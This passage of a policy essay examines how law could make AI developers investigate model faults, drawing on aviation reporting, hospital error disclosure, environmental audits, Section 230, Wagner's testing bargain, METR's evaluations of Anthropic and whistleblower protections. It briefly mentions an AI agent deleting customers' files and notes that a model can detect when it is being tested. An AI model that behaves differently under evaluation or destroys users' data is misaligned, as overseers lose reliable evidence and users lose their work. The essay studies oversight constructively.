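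A duty to investigate would require the developer to reproduce the problem, vary the instructions, examine the model's internals with whatever tools exist, and report the results. The developer might find that the agent deletes files in 2% of runs with ambiguous instructions and 1.5% of runs with clear ones. Ambiguity would then explain little of the problem, and the developer could report that without identifying the real cause. A regulator with access to the model could repeat the runs and check the figures.

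The developer could comply by reporting honestly that it failed to find the cause, so it would be less tempted to invent one. The duty would also become more demanding as methods improved. Ten years ago an investigator could have done little with a neural network's internals, but today a report on a repeated, specific failure might look incomplete if it ignored them.

A person refused a loan by a model needs to know whether to pay off a credit card or correct a mistake in their file. It doesn't help them to hear that the lender investigated and could not determine the reason. It makes sense to require explanations for decisions about individuals, where simpler models are available and the lender can choose not to use one it can't explain. The case for requiring investigation is stronger where the concern is a general-purpose model's behavior across millions of conversations.

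Investigation also has a weakness, because somebody has to decide what to investigate. If investigations began only after incidents, they would catch the deleted files, which customers notice, but miss the companion app, whose users are mostly content. A law could name certain questions in advance, such as how long-term use affects loneliness, and require a study with a comparison group even if nobody has complained. It could also set the study's size and deadline, so that a developer couldn't comply by surveying fifty satisfied subscribers.

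A developer that carried out such a study properly would still be producing evidence for the people who might sue it. In the untested product example, the full test costs the company $37 million, including $27 million in compensation and punitive damages. A legal duty can make it even more expensive not to investigate, but it doesn't reduce those damages unless it comes with a safe harbor.

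## How to make it safer to find out

A safe harbor shields people who investigate or report a problem from some of the consequences. In the untested product example, a complete safe harbor would spare the company punitive damages and stop victims from using its test report against it. But testing would still cost the company $13 million, compared with $10 million for not testing, so it wouldn't test.

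The safe harbor fails because staying ignorant costs the company no more than before. The test and the fix cost $10 million on average but save the company only $7 million in compensation, since victims can rarely prove their case. The table shows the company's expected costs, in millions of dollars, if victims could prove their case more often without the company's help.

| Victims' chance with outside evidence | Not looking | Looking, no safe harbor | Looking, full safe harbor |
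|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10 | 37 | 13 |
| 20% | 20 | 37 | 16 |
| 40% | 40 | 37 | 22 |

The safe harbor changes the company's decision only in the middle row. It lowers the threshold for testing from a 37% chance that victims can win on outside evidence to about 14%. In the last row the company would test anyway, so the safe harbor only cuts the damages the company expects to pay from $27 million to $12 million, at the victims' expense.

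### Pilots who report their own mistakes

In December 1974, a TWA airliner descended too early on its way to Dulles airport near Washington and hit a mountain, killing all 92 people on board. A United Airlines crew had nearly made the same mistake six weeks earlier. United had warned its pilots, but the warning never reached TWA's. The aviation regulator, the FAA, set up a national reporting program the next year. NASA took over collecting the reports in 1976 because pilots were reluctant to confess to the agency that could suspend their licenses.

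NASA removes the names from each report and publishes many of the reports in a database. A pilot who breaks a rule by accident and reports it within ten days can usually avoid a fine or suspension, although the FAA can still record the violation. The protection doesn't cover crimes, accidents or deliberate violations, and pilots can't rely on it if the FAA has found them in violation in the previous five years.

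The program has received more than two million reports. Pilots have a good reason to use it, because air traffic controllers may notice the mistake and report it themselves. Staying silent is therefore risky, unlike in the first row of the table, while filing a report takes little effort and gives the pilot some protection if someone else reports the mistake.

It is hard to say how much safer the program has made flying. Accident rates have fallen for many reasons, and we can't tell from voluntary reports how common a mistake is. Nobody is obliged to act on a report, either. After the second 737 MAX crash, the Dallas Morning News found at least five complaints about the plane in the database. In one, a captain called the flight manual "almost criminally insufficient".

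A pilot who files a report already knows what went wrong, so a reporting system like this spreads knowledge but doesn't make anyone investigate an open question. It could still help an AI company. An engineer who notices that a safety filter is off, as some were on the platforms Anthropic's contractors used, might mention it sooner if the report went to someone who couldn't punish them.

### Hospitals that admit errors

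The University of Michigan's hospitals began telling patients about medical errors in 2001 and had a full program by 2003. When a patient is hurt, the hospital investigates. If the care was unreasonable, it apologizes and offers compensation. Otherwise, it explains why the care was reasonable and defends itself in court if necessary.

*Liability Claims and Costs Before and After Implementation of a Medical Error Disclosure Program* (Kachalia et al., 2010) compared the years before and after the change. New claims fell from 7.03 to 4.52 a month per 100,000 patient encounters, and lawsuits from 2.13 to 0.75. The typical claim took 0.95 years to resolve, down from 1.36, and the hospitals' liability costs dropped by more than half. The study had no comparison group, and malpractice claims were falling across Michigan in the later years, so the program may have caused only part of the improvement.

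The results were better than some experts had expected. Most patients injured by negligence never sue, often because they don't know about the error. Studdert and colleagues estimated in *Disclosure of Medical Injury to Patients* (2007) that telling patients about such errors would very probably increase both claims and costs. A later study of similar programs at Massachusetts hospitals found fewer new claims at some of them and no worse trends at any. These results are weaker than Michigan's but still count against the prediction.

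Michigan's hospitals found a way to make knowledge of their mistakes useful without getting immunity, because a hospital that knows it was at fault can settle early and save on lawyers. Laws that protect only the apology seem to do less. Most states stop patients from using some expressions of sympathy or regret as evidence, but in *"Sorry" Is Never Enough* (2019), McMichael, Van Horn and Viscusi found that these laws did not reduce malpractice suits. For doctors who don't perform surgery, the laws slightly increased the chance of a suit.

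An AI developer could copy Michigan's approach for customers whose files its agent deleted, since they already know they have lost something. The approach is less attractive for the developer of a companion app, who would be telling millions of users about a harm that few of them would otherwise have traced to the app. Studdert and colleagues worried about exactly this situation.

### Companies that audit themselves

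Oregon passed a law in 1993 to protect companies that audit their own compliance with environmental rules, and about half the states later passed similar laws. Some of these laws make the audit reports privileged, which keeps them out of court. Others grant immunity from penalties to a company that reports a violation and fixes it.

The Environmental Protection Agency opposed the privilege because it could hide evidence. Under the agency's own 1995 policy, a company that finds a violation through a systematic audit, reports it promptly and corrects it can avoid the punitive part of the fine. It may still have to pay back whatever it gained by breaking the rule.

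Researchers disagree about whether this protection works. A 1998 survey by the National Conference of State Legislatures found little difference in auditing between facilities in states with and without protective laws. But Short and Toffel's *Coerced Confessions* (2008) found that facilities were more likely to report their own violations to the EPA if they had immunity. They were also more likely to report violations if regulators had recently taken enforcement action against them, which fits the idea that protection works best when staying quiet is risky.

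The two studies measured different things. A company that reports a violation may have known about it for years, so more reports don't prove that immunity led companies to look for violations. In *Big Field, Small Potatoes* (2004), Pfaff and Sanchirico found that the violations companies reported under the EPA's policy tended to be minor, such as missing paperwork.

Studies also disagree about the effect on pollution. Toffel and Short reported in 2011 that facilities that disclosed violations later complied better and had fewer accidental releases of toxic chemicals. But Evans, Liu and Stafford found in a study of Michigan manufacturers the same year that audits had no significant effect on long-term compliance with hazardous waste rules. Companies that disclose violations may be more conscientious than others, which would make the policy look more effective than it is.

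If legislators wanted to protect AI developers' test results, the EPA's approach would probably serve the public better than a privilege, because a developer would have to reveal and fix the problem to get the protection. A privilege would let the developer keep the finding secret and leave the problem unfixed.

### Websites that moderate what users post

American internet law once included an unusually clear penalty for knowing what was on one's own service. In *Cubby v. CompuServe* (1991), a federal judge compared the online service CompuServe to a bookstore and ruled that it was not liable for defamation in a newsletter it carried, because it hadn't reviewed the newsletter and had no reason to know what was in it.

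CompuServe's rival Prodigy advertised itself as a family service, used software to screen out offensive words, and had people enforce rules on its message boards. When an anonymous user accused the brokerage Stratton Oakmont of fraud, the firm sued Prodigy for $200 million. A New York court held in 1995 that Prodigy's moderation made it a publisher, which could be liable for what its users wrote. A service could therefore reduce its legal risk by not looking at what people posted.

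Congress removed this penalty in 1996 with Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act. Under the law, courts may not treat an online service as the publisher of material that somebody else provides, and the service isn't liable for removing objectionable material in good faith.

The next year, in *Zeran v. America Online*, a federal appeals court extended the protection to services that knew about a defamatory post. The plaintiff's phone number had appeared in fake advertisements for T-shirts mocking the Oklahoma City bombing. He argued that America Online should be liable once he had complained. The court replied that such liability would discourage services from investigating, since investigating more would more often turn up something they could be sued for.

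The objection to Section 230 is that it also protects a service that never looks at the content it hosts. Judge Frank Easterbrook pointed this out in *Doe v. GTE* (2003), a case about websites selling videos secretly filmed in locker rooms. He wrote that the law, as usually read, makes internet companies "indifferent to the content of information they host or transmit" because they avoid liability whether or not they take precautions.

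In *Herrick v. Grindr* (2019), Matthew Herrick said his former boyfriend had used fake profiles on the dating app to send more than a thousand strangers to his home and workplace. He and others complained to Grindr about 100 times and, by his account, got only automatic replies. The courts dismissed most of his claims as barred by Section 230.

Most large platforms moderate despite the immunity, because advertisers and users dislike a site full of abuse. The immunity matters mainly where this commercial reason to look for abuse is weak, because it removes the legal reason. Legal scholars Danielle Citron and Benjamin Wittes have proposed keeping the immunity only for services that take reasonable steps against unlawful uses they know about. A website that ignored 100 complaints would probably lose it.

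### Wagner's bargain

Wagner proposed a similar bargain for chemical makers that would raise the cost of ignorance and lower the cost of knowledge.

A manufacturer that couldn't show it had done even minimal testing would face a presumption that its product caused the victim's illness. The victim would have to prove only that the testing was inadequate, that the exposure was foreseeable, and that the product might have caused the harm. The manufacturer could still win by showing that its product was harmless. If the manufacturer had done the minimum testing, the ordinary rules would apply and the victim would have to prove causation.

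Manufacturers that did much more would be rewarded. A company that tested to the highest current standard, published the results and found a low risk would be immune from lawsuits, even if later research showed the product was harmful. The company would have to prove that its testing met the standard. Wagner also suggested a grace period of five to ten years so that companies could test their existing products or withdraw them.

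She wanted a national checklist to keep courts from arguing over what counts as adequate testing. Her provisional minimum was a single test on *Salmonella* bacteria. More than 80% of the chemicals it flags cause cancer in rodents, but it may miss over half of those that do. A company could therefore pass the test and still be selling a carcinogen. Her standard for immunity was much stricter, roughly what the EPA required for new pesticides or the FDA for drugs.

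Under this bargain, a company with a worrying *Salmonella* result would have met the minimum, and Wagner admits that the threat of lawsuits would then give it almost no reason to test further. She accepts this gap because a more refined rule would be less clear, and companies facing such large penalties need to know exactly what the law requires.

The immunity also leaves victims uncompensated when the best tests miss a flaw. In the untested product example, the test catches every flaw. If it missed one in five, there would be a 2% chance that the product was flawed and passed anyway, and victims would bear $20 million of expected damage without compensation. Wagner also worried about dishonest testing, and suggested criminal penalties for fraud and government certification for complicated studies.

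Even without legal reform, juries sometimes punish manufacturers for poor safety research. In *Havner*, a Bendectin case, the jury awarded $33.75 million despite weak evidence that the drug had caused the child's birth defects. According to research Wagner cites, jurors spent more time on the manufacturer's poor safety research than on any other evidence. Texas's supreme court overturned the verdict in 1997. Manufacturers can't safely ignore the risk of such a verdict, but because it may be overturned, they have less to fear from it than from a fixed presumption.

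A checklist would suit AI less well than chemicals, because a model such as Claude Sonnet 4.5 can detect that it is being tested. If passing a fixed set of tests brought immunity, developers would also have a strong incentive to train their models to pass them. Legislators could instead reward developers for investigating thoroughly and publishing what they find, but someone would then have to judge whether each investigation was thorough.

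### Letting outsiders look

Outside evaluators could make that judgment, and they might ask questions that a company would rather leave open. Anthropic announced in October, in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), that it had started giving employee-like access to a team from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. Anthropic said it couldn't publish everything relevant to its safety work, because some of it would help malicious actors or competitors, but evaluators would see the information and publish their conclusions.

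METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), the most ambitious example so far, estimates how much AI is speeding up the company's own research. A team equivalent to about two and a half full-time people worked there over eleven weeks and held about fifteen interviews, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR took no payment, though Anthropic gave it free use of its models. METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, but that the true figure could be nearer 1.3 or 3 times.

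Anthropic had the right to redact anything that wasn't already public, and it removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative. It said it was removing "confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". METR was free to disclose the redactions and published a list of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that the redactions included an analysis of what might slow further progress. He would have preferred fewer redactions but thought the report was worthwhile despite them.

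Anthropic's reason is plausible, since details of how it trains its models would be valuable to rivals. But nobody outside can check whether each redaction was necessary. Liam Byrne, who chairs a committee of Britain's House of Commons, asked for the full report in November, and Anthropic refused on December 4. *METR's Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic* (White, 2026), by Anthropic's head of UK and Ireland, conceded that the redactions make it hard for others to verify METR's work.

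Byrne replied the same day, asking for a confidential copy by December 11. He accepted that commercial secrecy could justify not publishing the material, but not withholding it from a committee that has to judge the risks. That seems right, although a committee can leak what it receives.

The redactions withhold evidence that Anthropic has, but the access still corrected the public record. The published version of Anthropic's August risk report said that AI was speeding up the company's research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version put the central estimate just below two and said it was plausible that the real figure was higher. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the risk of catastrophe had been low but found it plausible that the company had already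 crossed its own early warning threshold.

### Evaluators who need to be invited back

METR can study a company's private data only as long as the company allows it. It acknowledged this in its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, a pilot study of Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. Any of the companies could have withdrawn silently before approving the release of its private information. METR said its need for good working relationships affected how hard it resisted redactions. It sometimes left out unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor very relevant.

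Leaving out a weak claim is often just good editing. Letting companies withdraw without readers knowing they took part is more worrying, because the companies with the worst results have the most reason to withdraw.

Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that it is not, because METR has too few staff, Anthropic can revoke whatever authority METR has, and METR's people are too close to the company. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies. It is funded by donations, so it doesn't depend on the companies for income, but it still needs them to grant it access. In *Clarifying METR's auditing role*, METR denied ever claiming to have audited anything or to provide meaningful oversight.

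METR's dependence hasn't kept it from criticizing Anthropic. In May 2026, it publicly said that the company's February report did not adequately support its conclusion about the risks from automated research (METR, 2026). Anthropic gave METR more access a few months later. The terms of METR's reviews have also improved. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) was written under an older agreement that let Anthropic veto the whole review, though Anthropic made no redactions.

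An experiment in Gujarat, India, shows how much it can matter who hires the evaluator. Factories there had to pay private auditors to measure their pollution, and the auditors often reported readings just under the legal limit. In *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (2013), Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan found that auditors were 80% less likely to falsely report that a factory met the standard when they were instead assigned at random, paid from a central fund and subject to spot checks. The factories also cut their pollution.

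Assessing a frontier model is much harder than measuring smoke from a chimney, and few organizations could replace METR. A law could still guarantee evaluators' access and let a regulator choose the evaluators. This would come close to the independent checks Ramakrishnan wants. It would also create more evidence for plaintiffs, so developers would probably demand some protection in return.

### Employees and independent researchers

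Employees already have the access that evaluators have to ask for, but they can lose a lot by reporting what they find. *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?* (Dyck, Morse and Zingales, 2010) studied frauds at large American companies and found that in 82% of the cases with a named employee whistleblower, that person was fired, quit under duress or ended up with significantly different duties.

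California's SB 53 prohibits frontier developers from retaliating against employees who report a catastrophic danger or a violation of the law. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal reporting channel, send monthly updates to anyone who reports through it, and brief directors and officers every quarter. But the protection against retaliation covers only employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of critical incidents. An engineer on a product team who notices a problem may have to rely on more general laws.

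Protection from retaliation may not be enough, just as the safe harbor was not enough for the company in the first row of the table. Dyck and colleagues found that employees exposed 41% of the frauds in healthcare, where whistleblowers can often claim a share of the money the government recovers, but only 14% in other industries. People with nothing to gain by speaking up will often stay quiet, even if the law forbids their employer to fire them.

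Whistleblowers mostly expose what a company already knows, and fear of them can lead a company to keep its staff from finding things out. According to former Meta researchers, the company tightened its restrictions after Haugen's leak. The law can help by also protecting employees who report that research wasn't done. In California, an employee can report a developer for skipping a test promised in its safety framework, because breaking that promise is itself a violation.

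Companies can also lock out independent researchers. In 2021, Facebook disabled the accounts of New York University researchers who were collecting data from volunteers about political advertising. Facebook said it was protecting users' privacy. AI developers can likewise suspend people who try to make a model misbehave, even if they are looking for faults.

*A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre et al., 2024) asks developers to promise not to sue or suspend researchers who test models in good faith and follow rules for disclosing what they find. The US Justice Department set a partial precedent in 2022 when it told its prosecutors not to charge people for good-faith computer security research. A developer that wants to know about a fault anyway loses little by making such a promise. When the fault is profitable, outside research gives the developer a reason to look for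 it by raising victims' chances of proving their case. But researchers who can only send messages to a model can't examine its internals, so they could show that a companion app agrees with lonely users, but not why.
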